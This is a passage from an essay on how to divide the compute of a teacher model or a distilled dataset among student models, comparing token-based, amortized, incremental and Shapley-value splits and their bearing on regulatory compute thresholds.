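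Repeats should count when the teacher has to be run again. If C learned from the teacher's probabilities and the developer did not store them, each pass over 200 billion tokens would take another 1.6e23 FLOP of teacher compute, or 8e23 FLOP for five passes. All of it would count toward C, since no other student would use it.

### Dividing by the student's own training compute

A third option is to split the generation compute in proportion to the compute each student used for its own training. In the original example, with one pass each, A would take 59%, B 35% and C 6%. C's share would be 5.9e22 FLOP, less than a third of its share when splitting by tokens drawn.

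This key keeps the smallest models from carrying figures that consist almost entirely of a teacher's work. It also limits how much compute can be shifted to a throwaway student, which would absorb less than 1% of the shared compute even after ten passes. The drawback is that the teacher did the same work whether the student trained on its text had 2 billion parameters or 8 billion. The split also reveals little about how far each student depended on the teacher, because every student's share is the same multiple of its own training compute, 24.5 in the example. Repeated passes still affect the split because they add to a student's training compute. If C made five passes, its share would rise from 6% to 24%.

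DeepSeek's students show how far the two keys can diverge. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on the same 800,000 or so samples, with two to three passes for each model. The table divides the 5,000 GPU-hours spent creating the data among the six students by each key. It takes parameter counts from the models' names and assumes that every student made the same number of passes, which makes each student's training compute proportional to its parameter count. The last column gives the AIME 2024 scores that DeepSeek measured.

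| Student | GPU-hours by tokens drawn | GPU-hours by own training | Share by own training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 833 | 57 | 1.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 833 | 264 | 5.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 8B | 833 | 302 | 6.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 833 | 528 | 10.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 833 | 1,208 | 24.2% | 72.6% |
| Llama 70B | 833 | 2,642 | 52.8% | 70.0% |

If the dataset's compute is split by tokens drawn, each of the six students gets a sixth, because each used the whole dataset. If it is split in proportion to each student's own training compute, the largest gets about 53% and the smallest about 1%. The number of passes each student made over the data affects the second split but not the first. If the 70-billion-parameter student made three passes and the others two, its share under the second split would be 63%, and in the reverse case it would be 43%.

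"Own training" is ambiguous for students like these. The figures above cover only DeepSeek's fine-tuning, but the students started from models that Alibaba and Meta had already trained using far more compute. If the key included that earlier training, the division of DeepSeek's data compute would depend on how many tokens those two companies had used, possibly years before.

Counting tokens drawn also requires choosing a tokenizer. Qwen and Llama models split text into tokens differently, so the same file has a different token count for each. Using the teacher's tokenizer gives one count per file, and it suits this purpose because the teacher's compute depends on the number of tokens the teacher generated.

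It is also unclear how many users the dataset had. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's own base model on the data for two to three passes while developing R1, which makes R1 a seventh user alongside the six distilled models. Including it would lower equal shares from 16.7% to 14.3%. If shares were instead proportional to each model's own training compute, R1's share would be 22%, since it has 37 billion active parameters, and the largest student's share would fall from 53% to 41%. R1 should be counted because training it was one of the main reasons for making the dataset.

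### When the teacher also serves customers

The same formula can divide the compute used to train the teacher, but there are often many more users to include. Many teachers answer customers' questions as well as writing training data, and both uses rely on the same training. A natural way to divide this compute is by the number of tokens the teacher generates over its lifetime. Rejected text should count here, because the teacher's output for customers also includes answers that nobody found useful.

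Suppose the invented teacher generates 1.25e14 tokens before its developer retires it. The dataset took 1.25e12 of them, or 1%, so it carries 1% of the 3.6e25 FLOP of teacher training compute. If the teacher has no other use, the dataset carries all of it. Dividing the dataset's part by tokens drawn, and adding generation compute and the students' own training, gives these figures:

| | Teacher also serves customers | Dataset is the teacher's only output |
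|---|---|---|
| Teacher training compute carried by the dataset | 3.6e23 | 3.6e25 |
| Total for A | 7.0e23 | 1.85e25 |
| Total for B | 4.2e23 | 1.11e25 |
| Total for C | 2.7e23 | 7.4e24 |

A's total is 26 times as large in the second column, although its data, training and abilities are the same. A and B would both exceed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in one column and fall far below it in the other.

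The more tokens a teacher generates, the less of its training compute is assigned to each one. Training took 6 × *Nₜ* × *Dₜ* FLOP, where *Nₜ* is the teacher's parameter count and *Dₜ* is the number of tokens it trained on, and generating a token takes 2 × *Nₜ* FLOP. If the teacher generates *L* tokens in total, each token's share of the training compute is 3*Dₜ*/*L* times the compute for generating it, regardless of the teacher's size. The two amounts are equal when the teacher has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on, which is 45 trillion for the invented teacher. If that teacher generates 125 trillion tokens, the training share is 36% of the generation compute. If the dataset is its only output, the training share is 36 times the generation compute.

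Popular models pass this point quickly. Google reported that customers had put 100 trillion tokens through its Gemini 4 Neon model by 4 December 2026, less than three weeks after its launch, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That count appears to include both the text customers sent and the text the model wrote. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens of student data equal about 2.6% of what V3 and R1 together wrote for customers on that one day in February 2025. If the two models had kept up that rate for a year, the dataset and the estimated rejected text would together make up about 0.03% of their output. Training their common base model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3e24 FLOP. The students' combined share would be about 1e21 FLOP.

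Counting only generated tokens probably still overstates the students' share. Reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one, and customers often send long documents. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the same DeepSeek figures, reports 608 billion input tokens for that day. The system reused stored results for 342 billion of them and had to process the other 266 billion. Including those 266 billion lowers the student dataset's share of the day's work from 2.6% to about 1%.

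The best argument for letting the compute assigned to a student depend on the teacher's other users is that they share the teacher. If a company builds a model for millions of customers and uses 1% of its output as training data, it did not build the model for the students, and assigning them the whole 3.6e25 FLOP would leave none for the customers. A proportional split also falls between the existing rules. For a very popular teacher, a student's share approaches zero, as under the Commission's exclusion of teacher training. For a teacher that a developer builds in secret to train one student, the share equals the full amount that Casper and colleagues want to count, so the distillation loophole stays closed in the case where it matters most.

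A developer could change the result with little extra compute. The invented developer could bring A's total below 10^25 FLOP by having the teacher generate about 1.1 trillion tokens for other users, which would take 9e23 FLOP, or 2.5% of the teacher's training compute. At its February 2025 rate, DeepSeek would generate that many tokens in a week of ordinary service. A developer could give the tokens away or have the teacher write text that nobody reads, so the loophole would reopen for anyone with a modest free product.

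Outsiders would also struggle to check the figure. Companies often keep detailed usage secret for commercial reasons, and when a teacher's weights are public, as R1's are, even the developer doesn't know how much text other people generate with it. In addition, no one knows a teacher's lifetime output when its first student is ready.

Splitting by tokens treats all tokens as equally valuable, which is doubtful. A customer reads an answer once, whereas a student trained on it may answer similar questions for years, perhaps replacing the teacher for many customers. A student that draws 1% of the teacher's tokens could therefore get much more than 1% of its value. This is a reason to be wary of assigning students very small shares of the teacher's compute, but it doesn't establish how large the shares should be.

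For regulation, the dependence on popularity seems to me a serious defect, because a company can change the figure without changing the model.

### Tokens do not measure what a student gained

The same doubt applies to the division among the students. Tokens drawn measure how much text a student trained on, but students can gain very different amounts from the same quantity. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one copy of Olmo3-7B for 128 passes on 400 reasoning answers and another for one pass on 51,200 answers that included those 400. Both copies made 51,200 training updates, but the first scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the test.

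Suppose these two versions were students sharing one dataset. If the answers have similar average lengths, splitting by tokens drawn would assign 99.2% of the generation compute to the weaker model and 0.8% to the stronger one. Counting repeats, or splitting by each model's own training compute, would give each half. That split is less perverse, but it still does not reflect the difference in what they learned.

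The gain also depends on the student model. After 128 passes over the same 400 answers, Olmo3-7B averaged 38.4% across the three tests and the smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 12.4%. Qwen3-4B did best, at 29.1%, with 8 passes over 6,400 answers. Every token-based key would assign the two models equal shares for the 400 answers.

The teacher's compute is no better a guide to how much a student benefits. Busbridge and colleagues observed a "capacity gap", in which improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse because the student can no longer imitate it well. Student size also seems to be a poor guide. In DeepSeek's table, the 70-billion-parameter student scored slightly lower on AIME 2024 than the 32-billion one, though it would bear more than twice the share under the own-training key.

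Dividing the compute by the gain itself would be unreliable because, as Erben and colleagues argued, complete records would not show how much compute had turned into better data, and even a measured gain could not be converted reliably into FLOP. Their figures for Tülu 405B illustrate the second problem. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2. The 3 points are about 5% of the final score, and 5% of the 4e25 FLOP used for the original training is 2e24. That is some 4,000 times the roughly 5e20 FLOP the stage used, and a different test or starting point would give a different amount.

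Someone who favors splitting by tokens drawn can accept all of this, because dividing a known quantity of compute does not require a theory of learning. Tenants in a shared building may split the heating bill by floor area without believing that warmth is proportional to it, because anyone can measure the floor and they agreed on the method before the bill arrived. Similarly, the developer can use its training records to count the tokens drawn, and another person can repeat the count.

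I think this reply works for accounts of where compute or energy went, which mainly need a consistent way to split a total. It is weaker when a threshold is meant to identify the most capable models, because agreeing on a key does not make the resulting figure track capability. Agreement may also be hard to reach. DeepSeek owned all six of its students, so nobody had a reason to object to either column of GPU-hours. If six companies had shared the dataset, the smallest model's share would have changed fifteenfold with the choice of key, and the makers of the smallest and largest models would have wanted opposite choices. The companies would have to settle on a key before anyone knew which students would use the data.

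## Spreading the cost over students not yet trained

The first student's share depends on the total use by all students, including those not yet trained, so it can't be calculated from an agreed key alone. Suppose the invented developer reports A before it trains B and C. A has then used every token drawn from the dataset, so its share is the whole 1e24 FLOP. Once B and C have trained, the same calculation gives A a share of 5e23 FLOP.

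Companies have this problem with anything they buy once and use for years. A manufacturer that pays $1 million for a machine estimates how many items it will produce and adds a small part of the price to the cost of each, rather than adding it all to the first. Spreading a one-time cost this way is called *amortization*, although accountants usually say depreciation when the asset is physical. Amortizing the compute of a teacher or dataset means forecasting which students will use it and assigning each a share in advance.

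### Turning a switch into a fraction

The distillation formula from Busbridge and colleagues already leaves room for such a forecast:

compute ≈ 6NₛDₛ + *g* × 2NₜDₛ + *p* × 6NₜDₜ

The factors *g*, for running the teacher, and *p*, for training it, work as switches that can also take values between 0 and 1.

Busbridge and colleagues compared ordinary training with distillation under four settings of the switches, holding the total compute equal.

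| Scenario | *g* | *p* | Distilled student compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0 | 0 | Better on small budgets, equal on large ones |
| Teacher inference | 1 | 0 | Better on small budgets, equal on large ones |
| Teacher pretraining | 0 | 1 | Worse, but similar on very large budgets |
| Teacher pretraining and inference | 1 | 1 | Worse, but similar on very large budgets |

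The comparison uses a formula that predicts a student's error from its size, its training tokens and the teacher's error. Busbridge and colleagues fitted it to experiments with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They find that even when the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation uses compute more efficiently than ordinary training only while the student's compute or tokens stay below a limit, which is higher for larger students. Above that limit, ordinary training matches distillation, because distillation changes how a student learns without changing what a model of its size can represent.

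With *g* at 1 and a small budget, distillation is better when *p* is 0 and worse when *p* is 1, so the result must switch at some value in between. Setting *p* to 1/K divides the teacher's training compute equally among K students. With ten students, *p* is 0.1, and each student's total includes 3.6e24 of the 3.6e25 FLOP used to train the invented teacher.

In a footnote to *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026) suggest the same fraction for carbon emissions, with each of a teacher's K students assigned 1/K of the teacher's production footprint. This equal split is an option for carbon accounting, not a rule for reporting compute, and they did not use it in their own experiments. In their main tests, on machine translation, they assigned the teacher's whole training footprint to the student. In a smaller test with Qwen3 models, they assigned none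 of it because they could not reliably reconstruct the teachers' training emissions.

Setting *g* to 1/K recovers the teacher's compute only if all K students train on the same text, because the second term of the formula grows with each student's own tokens. For A, B and C with *g* at 1/3, the second terms add up to about 2.7e23 FLOP, although the teacher used 1e24. Rejected text accounts for 6e23 of the shortfall, because the formula is for a teacher that reads existing text and discards nothing. The rest is missing because B and C used only part of the dataset. In on-policy distillation, *g* has to stay at 1 because each student needs its own scores.

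The third scenario sets *g* to 0 and *p* to 1, two assumptions that can conflict. If enough students reuse the stored logits to make each one's share of the teacher's passes negligible, they also share the compute used to train the teacher, so *p* should fall along with *g*. For a single student, the combination makes sense only if the developer saves the logits while training the teacher, a case that Busbridge and colleagues also mention.

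The settings also affect which teacher a developer should build. If only the compute for running the teacher counts, the best teacher is a small one trained on as much text as possible. In the paper's numerical search, the teacher's training tokens rose to the maximum allowed, 10^17. The usual compute-efficient balance between size and tokens is best if only the compute for training the teacher counts. A developer that expects many students counts almost none of the teacher's training compute toward each one, so it has a reason to train the teacher for much longer than a developer that expects a single student.

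However, more training does not always make a better teacher. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's accuracy on a set of benchmarks by 4.3% on average. Training that teacher on 300 billion tokens took ten times the compute, and it then raised accuracy by only 2.8%, though it improved the student's prediction of held-out text more. A teacher that suits one student may therefore suit another less well, which limits how many students a developer can expect to share it.

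### How many students repay the teacher's work

Lambert and Luccioni measured a turning point of this kind for energy. Their 32-billion-parameter teacher and three sizes of student all came from the openly documented OLMo-2 family. They trained the students on the original answers in each dataset, on answers generated by the teacher, or on the teacher's stored scores for the 100 most likely tokens at each position. The datasets covered instruction following, mathematics and programming. Each run used a single H100 chip. They sampled its power draw twice a second, recorded each stage separately and averaged the results over datasets and repeated runs.

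| Energy in kWh | 1B student | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning: student's training | 6.30 | 18.45 | 33.15 |
| Teacher-written text: generation | 10.60 | 10.60 | 10.60 |
| Teacher-written text: student's training | 5.35 | 16.60 | 28.65 |
| Stored scores: running the teacher | 11.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| Stored scores: student's training | 5.20 | 16.35 | 30.05 |
| Data preparation and evaluation, any method | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.45 |

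Generating the text takes the same amount of energy whatever the student's size, so its share of the total falls from 64% for the smallest student to 26% for the largest. The distilled students use less energy for their own training than the ordinary ones because they stop improving after fewer steps. If enough students share the teacher's output, their combined savings at least equal the energy used to produce it.

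The break-even number follows from setting two totals equal. Training K ordinary students takes K times the energy of one. Training K distilled students takes the teacher's energy once, plus K times the energy of one distilled student. The totals match when:

K = teacher's energy ÷ (ordinary student's training energy − distilled student's training energy)

The stage figures give these values:

| Method | 1B | 7B | 13B |
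|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text | 10.60 ÷ 0.95 = 11.2 | 10.60 ÷ 1.85 = 5.7 | 10.60 ÷ 4.50 = 2.4 |
| Stored scores | 11.00 ÷ 1.10 = 10.0 | 11.00 ÷ 2.10 = 5.2 | 11.00 ÷ 3.10 = 3.5 |

These match the thresholds that Lambert and Luccioni report, except that a machine-converted copy of their paper shows 23 for 13-billion-parameter students trained on teacher-written text. The measurements give 2.4, so the original probably reads "2–3" and the conversion lost the dash.

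The formula assumes that all K students are the same size, but students of different sizes can also offset the energy used to generate the teacher's text if their combined savings are large enough. Training one student of each size on the same text would save 0.95 + 1.85 + 4.50 = 7.3 kWh, less than the 10.6 kWh used for generation. Training two of each size would save 14.6 kWh, more than enough to offset it.

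A student that breaks even on energy can still be a worse model. Lambert and Luccioni scored each student by the average fraction of the teacher's benchmark results that it matched. At 1 billion parameters, the student trained on teacher-written text scored 0.71 and the ordinary one 0.69. At 13 billion, the scores were 0.85 and 0.99 respectively. Even if enough students shared the text to make each one's share of the generation energy negligible, each 13-billion-parameter student would still take 30.1 kWh, while an ordinary 7-billion-parameter student took 19.5 kWh and scored 0.90. These averages are hard to reconcile with Lambert and Luccioni's conclusion that, with reuse, teacher-written text can become more energy-efficient at higher quality targets.

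The thresholds for small students are also sensitive to small differences in energy use. If the 1-billion-parameter student had used 0.3 kWh more to train on teacher-written text, about 6% more, its break-even number would have risen from 11 to 16. Lambert and Luccioni warn that the numbers are specific to their hardware and models. The thresholds also exclude the energy used to train the teacher, so they cover only offsetting the energy it used afterward.

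Their K counts training runs, including repeats with different settings, rather than finished models. The documentation of MaxText, a software library for training language models, similarly describes one distillation option as using the least compute for users who plan several student experiments and whose teacher takes a lot of compute to run. Counting runs makes sense when deciding whether to save a teacher's output. But if a developer runs ten experiments and releases one model, dividing by runs assigns 90% of the shared compute to models that are never released. A forecast meant for public reporting should exclude those models, just as it should exclude throwaway students.

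Using a student in place of its teacher can also offset the emissions from distillation. Attieh and colleagues distilled a translation model with 209 million parameters into one with 16 million, which emits less carbon per token translated. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities had to translate between 285 million and 1.2 billion tokens from English into Icelandic to offset the emissions from its distillation, depending on how many requests the system processed together.

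In that comparison, it would be wrong to assign 1/K of the teacher's training to the student and all of it to the alternative of using the teacher directly. The teacher has to exist in both cases, so its training cancels out. Counting only part of it on the student's side could make the student appear to save compute from the first token. Amortized shares are useful for reporting, but the decision to train another student should depend only on what that student adds.

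### Families that developers plan in advance

Forecasting is easier if a developer plans the students together with the teacher. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes training Llama 4 Maverick to match the much larger Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training. Meta says this "amortizes the computational cost" of the teacher's forward passes for most of the student's data. Training Behemoth on a text already required a forward pass, which produced the probabilities Maverick needed. Meta ran Behemoth separately only on data it added for the student.

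Meta's amortization spreads the compute of the teacher's forward passes over training the teacher and teaching the student, not over several students. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token and Maverick 17 billion. By the usual approximations, avoiding a separate teacher pass therefore saved 5.76e11 FLOP per token, more than five times the 1.02e11 needed to train Maverick on it.

Under this arrangement, the passes count as teacher training compute, which the European Commission excludes. A separate run over the same text after Behemoth's training would probably count as generation compute. Behemoth was still in training when Meta released Maverick in April 2025, so nobody yet knew the total compute to divide or how many students would share it.

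NVIDIA goes further and trains a whole family of models in one run. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) started from a model with 30 billion parameters and used 160 billion training tokens to produce versions with 23 billion and 12 billion parameters inside it. The smaller versions consist of the parent's most important parts, and a frozen copy of the parent is the teacher for all sizes. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) explains that earlier compression methods needed separate runs for each model, so the number of training tokens rose in proportion to the number of models in the family.

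Here the developer knows the number of students before the run starts. The parent uses 3.6 billion parameters per token, so its passes as a teacher took about 1.2e21 FLOP, or 5.8e20 for each of the two new models. If the full-size model counts as a third student, because the run also updates it, each share falls to 3.8e20. The students' own training is now shared too, because the 12-billion-parameter model sits inside the larger ones and a batch that trains it also changes them. Each batch trains one size, so the training compute could be divided in proportion to the number of batches for each size, but that would ignore this overlap.

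Expecting to reuse a teacher can also make developers less careful about its efficiency. In *Teacher Retains Full Tokens, Student Merges Efficiently* (2026), the developers train a teacher to predict responses to advertisements and store its predictions for later student models. They say they put little emphasis on the teacher's efficiency because they train it only once. This is sensible if many students use the predictions, but if few do, each student's share of the teacher's compute will be large.

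### Equal, use-based and declining shares

A developer that cannot plan the whole family of students in advance needs a schedule that sets how much of the shared compute to assign to each student as it appears. The schedules below come from financial accounting. The figures are for the hypothetical dataset, which took 1e24 FLOP to generate, and assume that the developer forecasts ten students, each trained on all 500 billion kept tokens.

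The simplest schedule, known as the straight-line method, divides the compute by the forecast number of students. Each of the ten bears 1e23 FLOP.

The units-of-production method instead divides the compute by the total number of tokens that students are forecast to draw. If the forecast is ten students drawing 500 billion tokens each, the total is 5 trillion, and each token is assigned 2e11 FLOP. A is then assigned 1e23 FLOP, B 6e22 and C 4e22. Under equal shares, C would be assigned the same 1e23 as A despite using less than half as much data. If the developer had correctly forecast that A, B and C would be the only students, each token would be assigned 1e12 FLOP, and the shares would match those from splitting by tokens drawn, because the two methods differ only in whether they use a forecast or the final total.

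Declining schedules assign more compute to earlier students. Accountants use them for assets that lose value quickly, as a teacher may, because developers often replace their models. If the forecast is ten students, the double-declining-balance method assigns each student 20% of the remaining compute, so the first gets 2e23 FLOP, the second 1.6e23 and the tenth 2.7e22. The sum-of-the-years'-digits method assigns 10/55 of the total to the first student, 9/55 to the second and so on down to 1/55 for the tenth, so the ten shares add up to the total.

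The table gives the total compute assigned to all students under each schedule if the developer keeps its original forecast of ten.

| Students that appear | Equal shares | Declining balance | Sum of the years' digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3e23 | 4.9e23 | 4.9e23 |
| 10 | 1e24 | 8.9e23 | 1e24 |
| 20 | 2e24, or 1e24 if charging stops after ten | 9.9e23 | 1e24 |

The declining balance can never assign more compute than the teacher used, since each student takes only part of what remains. It also leaves less unassigned if few students are trained. But it assigns the first student more than seven times as much as the tenth, even if the two are identical.

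The forecast has a larger effect when teacher training compute is included. The invented teacher's training and generation together took 3.7e25 FLOP. With equal shares, A's total is 1.24e25 FLOP if the developer forecasts three students and 9.3e24 FLOP if it forecasts four. If a threshold of 1e25 FLOP applied to these totals, the developer could bring A below it by announcing one more student. Unlike bringing in extra customers for the teacher, this would take no compute.

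### When the forecast is wrong

If a developer divides a teacher's 1e24 FLOP among ten forecast students, each is assigned 1e23. If only three students appear, 7e23 FLOP is never assigned to any student. If twenty appear and each is assigned 1e23, the total is twice what the teacher used. The developer can correct the total by assigning nothing after the tenth student, but then none of the teacher's compute is counted for the last ten, although they trained on the same data.

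Across many datasets these errors can cancel out. Suppose each of a company's datasets took 1e24 FLOP to generate, and half serve 3 students while the other half serve 17, for an average of ten. If the company forecasts ten students per dataset, it assigns each student 1e23 FLOP. That adds up to 3e23 FLOP for a dataset with 3 students and 1.7e24 for one with 17, which averages 1e24. An unbiased forecast therefore gives the right total for the company, even though the amount assigned is 70% off for every dataset. If the company stops assigning compute after the tenth student, the datasets with 17 students are assigned only 1e24 FLOP each, and the average falls to 6.5e23. A regulator that wanted to detect inflated forecasts could look for a company whose datasets regularly end with compute left unassigned.

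Film studios face similar uncertainty, since they pay for a film before they know what it will earn. Under US accounting standards, a studio generally spreads a film's cost in proportion to revenue. Each year it divides that year's revenue by all the revenue it expected from the start of the year onward, and charges that fraction of the cost still on its books at the start of the year. Suppose a film costs $100 million and the studio expects $200 million in revenue. If the film earns $80 million in its first year, the studio charges $40 million of the cost to that year, or 50 cents for each dollar earned. If it then expects only $80 million more, it spreads the remaining $60 million over that amount, at 75 cents per dollar, and leaves the first year's charge unchanged.

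A compute rule could revise forecasts in the same way. Suppose the developer has assigned 1e23 FLOP to each of three students and has 7e23 left to assign. If it now expects only two more students, it assigns 3.5e23 to each. If it expects seventeen more, it assigns about 4.1e22 to each. The shares add up to 1e24 if the new forecast is right, and the developer doesn't change its earlier reports. But only the later students' shares are adjusted, so two models trained on the same tokens can have shares that differ by a factor of 3.5 because the developer's first forecast was wrong.

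This works only if more students are trained. If the third is the last, no later student can take the remaining 7e23 FLOP. When a failed film's fair value is less than the cost still on the books, the studio writes down the film and records the difference as a loss. The studio doesn't charge that amount against future ticket sales, but it still appears in the company's accounts.

Written-off compute would likewise have to be reported somewhere. A developer could publish a company-level figure for shared compute not assigned to any model. The three students' 3e23 FLOP and the 7e23 written off would then add up to what the teacher used. Without such a figure, the remainder would go unreported. The compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York apply to individual models, so compute written off at company level would not count toward any of them.

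The timing of the write-off would also need a different test, because FLOP already spent have no fair value to compare with. A rule could require the write-off when the developer retires the dataset, or after a year without a new student. An open dataset might never meet either condition, since anyone can start training another student on it.

Write-offs would also give developers a reason to exaggerate their forecasts. A developer could forecast 100 students, train only A and write off 99% of the generation compute. A would then be assigned 1e22 FLOP, less than half of what its own training took. US film accounting limits such exaggeration by generally counting only revenue expected within ten years of a film's release. A compute rule would need a much shorter period, or could count only students whose training the developer has already scheduled. It could also reassign the remainder to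 the existing students, but the developer would then have to change figures it has already reported.

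## How the order of use changes each student's share

A developer can avoid both forecasts and later corrections by assigning each student all the compute for the tokens it is the first to use, and none for tokens that an earlier student has used. Under this rule, known as incremental charging, each student's share depends on when it trains. The shares below again come from the invented example.

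### Charging only for new tokens

Each kept token in the hypothetical dataset took 2e12 FLOP, including the compute for rejected text. If A trains first, it uses all 500 billion tokens, so its share is the full 1e24 FLOP. B and C then use only tokens that A has already used, so their shares are zero. If C trains first, its share is 4e23 FLOP for its 200 billion tokens. B then uses 100 billion tokens that C did not, for a share of 2e23 FLOP, and A is the first to use the remaining 200 billion, for a share of 4e23 FLOP.

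The three students can train in six different orders. The table gives their charges in units of 1e23 FLOP.

| Order of training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 6.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 |

The students' shares add up to 10 in every order, so the rule is conserving. It also reflects the compute each decision caused, since training B takes no further generation compute once A exists. Each share is easy to audit because it depends only on records that exist when the student is released.

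The main objection is that identical models get different figures. If the developer trains an exact copy of A a month later, A's share is 1e24 FLOP and the copy's is zero. The developer also chooses the order, and can exploit it with very little compute. A throwaway student with 10 million parameters could make one pass over the whole dataset for 3e19 FLOP. If it went first, it would be assigned all 1e24 FLOP of generation compute, and A's total would fall from 1.02e24 to 2.4e22 FLOP.

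The argument from causation is also weaker than it seems. If the developer had never trained A, it would still have generated 300 billion kept tokens for B. Leaving out A would have saved only 4e23 FLOP, yet A's share is 1e24 FLOP if it trains first. The other 6e23 went into tokens that B also needed, and it is assigned to A only because A trained earlier. Assigning each student only the compute its absence would have saved doesn't work either, because A would get 4e23, B and C would get nothing, and 6e23 would be left unassigned.

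The rule also needs a definition of "first". A large student can start training before a small one and finish after it, so the start date and the release date can give different orders. And if the developer generates the whole dataset before C trains, 6e23 FLOP is not assigned to any student until B and A train.

### Charging the k-th user one k-th

A natural compromise is to assign each new student a smaller share of a token's compute. The first student to use the token is assigned all of its compute, the second half and the third a third. Each student's share is what it would get if the compute were split equally among the students that had used the token so far, including itself.

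If the developer never revises earlier charges, the total exceeds the teacher's compute. Three students that use the same data are charged 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 times what the teacher used, and a hundred are charged 5.19 times as much. The total has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, passing ten times the teacher's compute only with the 12,367th student. Charging each student the full amount would bring the total to a hundred times the teacher's compute with just a hundred students.

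If the students come in the order A, B, C, their charges are 10, 3 and 1.33, which add up to 14.33. In the reverse order, C is charged 4, B 4 and A 6.33, which gives the same total. The order changes which students bear the excess but not its size, because a token with three users adds 1.83 times its compute to the total in any order.

In both orders, the last student's share equals its average in the table above, which is 1.33 for C and 6.33 for A. When the last student arrives, the developer knows how many students use each token, so an equal split calculated at that point is final. The earlier students' shares would also match their averages if the developer recalculated them then.

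### Averaging over all the orders

The bottom row of the table is an example of the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Cost-sharing in Parking Games* (2023) explains that this method assigns each participant the amount it would be expected to add to the total if everyone joined in a random order. The shares don't depend on the actual order because the method averages over every possible order.

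For a shared dataset, this average splits each token's compute equally among the students that use the token. Suppose *k* students use a token. In any order, the first of these students bears all of the token's compute. Each student is first in 1/*k* of all orders, so each bears 1/*k* of the compute on average. A student's total share is the sum of its shares for individual tokens, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the result holds for the whole dataset.

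In units of 1e23 FLOP, the example works out as follows:

- All three students use 200 billion tokens, which took 4, so each bears 1.33.
- A and B share another 100 billion, which took 2, so each bears 1.
- A alone uses the remaining 200 billion, which took 4.

A's share is therefore 1.33 + 1 + 4 = 6.33, B's is 1.33 + 1 = 2.33 and C's is 1.33.

The token-by-token method also makes the calculation practical. Ten students can train in 3.6 million different orders, and *Cost-sharing in Parking Games* cites a proof that computing the Shapley value is in general as hard as some of the hardest counting problems. For a dataset, the token-by-token method only requires the developer to record how many students used each document.

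*Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) lists four properties that together single out the Shapley value, since no other way of dividing costs has all of them:

- The shares add up to the total cost.
- Two participants that would add the same cost to any group of the others bear equal shares.
- A participant that would add no cost to any group bears nothing.
- Dividing two costs separately and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing both costs together.

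Incremental charging lacks the second property, because it can charge a student and its exact copy different amounts. The 1/*k* rule without revision lacks both the first and second properties. Splitting by tokens drawn, which gives A, B and C shares of 5, 3 and 2, lacks the fourth.

### The airport runway problem

Economists have studied almost the same problem for airports. As the survey *Airport Problems* (2014) defines it, larger planes need longer runways, and a runway long enough for the largest plane serves all the others at no extra cost. The standard solution divides the runway into sections. All planes share the cost of the section that even the smallest needs, all but the smallest share the next section, and so on until the largest planes pay for the last section alone. Littlechild and Owen showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* that a rule already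 proposed for landing charges gives the Shapley value.

The three students fit this pattern because A's tokens include all of B's, and B's include all of C's. C, which needs only the first 200 billion tokens, is like the small plane that needs only part of the runway, and A is like the large plane that needs all of it. The airport rule charges a plane for each landing, but here a student's repeated passes over stored text do not add to its share.

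The Shapley value is the only rule for all cost-sharing problems that satisfies the four properties. It might not be the only one for runways alone, because a rule then has to satisfy the properties in fewer cases. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited* starts from properties that a division of runway costs should have and proves that only the Shapley value satisfies them.

In practice, students' data will often overlap without one set containing another. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) covers this case with a version of the airport problem in which identical planes fly to different sets of cities and each city has its own runway. Each document in a dataset corresponds to one city's runway. Dehez and Tellone (2008), in *Data games*, use a similar method to decide how companies that pool existing data should compensate the owners. They treat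 each item of data as a separate small problem and add up the results.

The equal split per token also guarantees that no group of students bears more compute than it would if the other students did not exist. On its own, the group would bear all the compute for every token it uses, and its share falls for each of those tokens that a student outside the group also uses. In the example, B and C together bear 3.67, while generating their data alone would have taken 6. Economists call the set of divisions with this property the core. If several companies shared the compute of a dataset, a division in the core would give none of them a reason to leave and generate its own.

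### How the result differs from splitting by tokens drawn

The Shapley value assigns A 6.33, rather than the 5 it gets when compute is split by tokens drawn, because B and C get no share of the compute for tokens that only A uses. The two methods agree if every token has the same number of users. If C drew the 200 billion tokens that B leaves out, every token would have two users, and both methods would assign 5 to A, 3 to B and 2 to C.

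Splitting by tokens drawn can also assign a group of students more compute than they would need alone. Suppose we replace B with a copy of C that draws the same 200 billion tokens. The two small students account for 400 billion of the 900 billion tokens drawn, so their combined share is 4.44e23 FLOP. Generating data for only those two would have taken 4e23 FLOP. Under the Shapley value, their combined share would be 2.67e23 FLOP.

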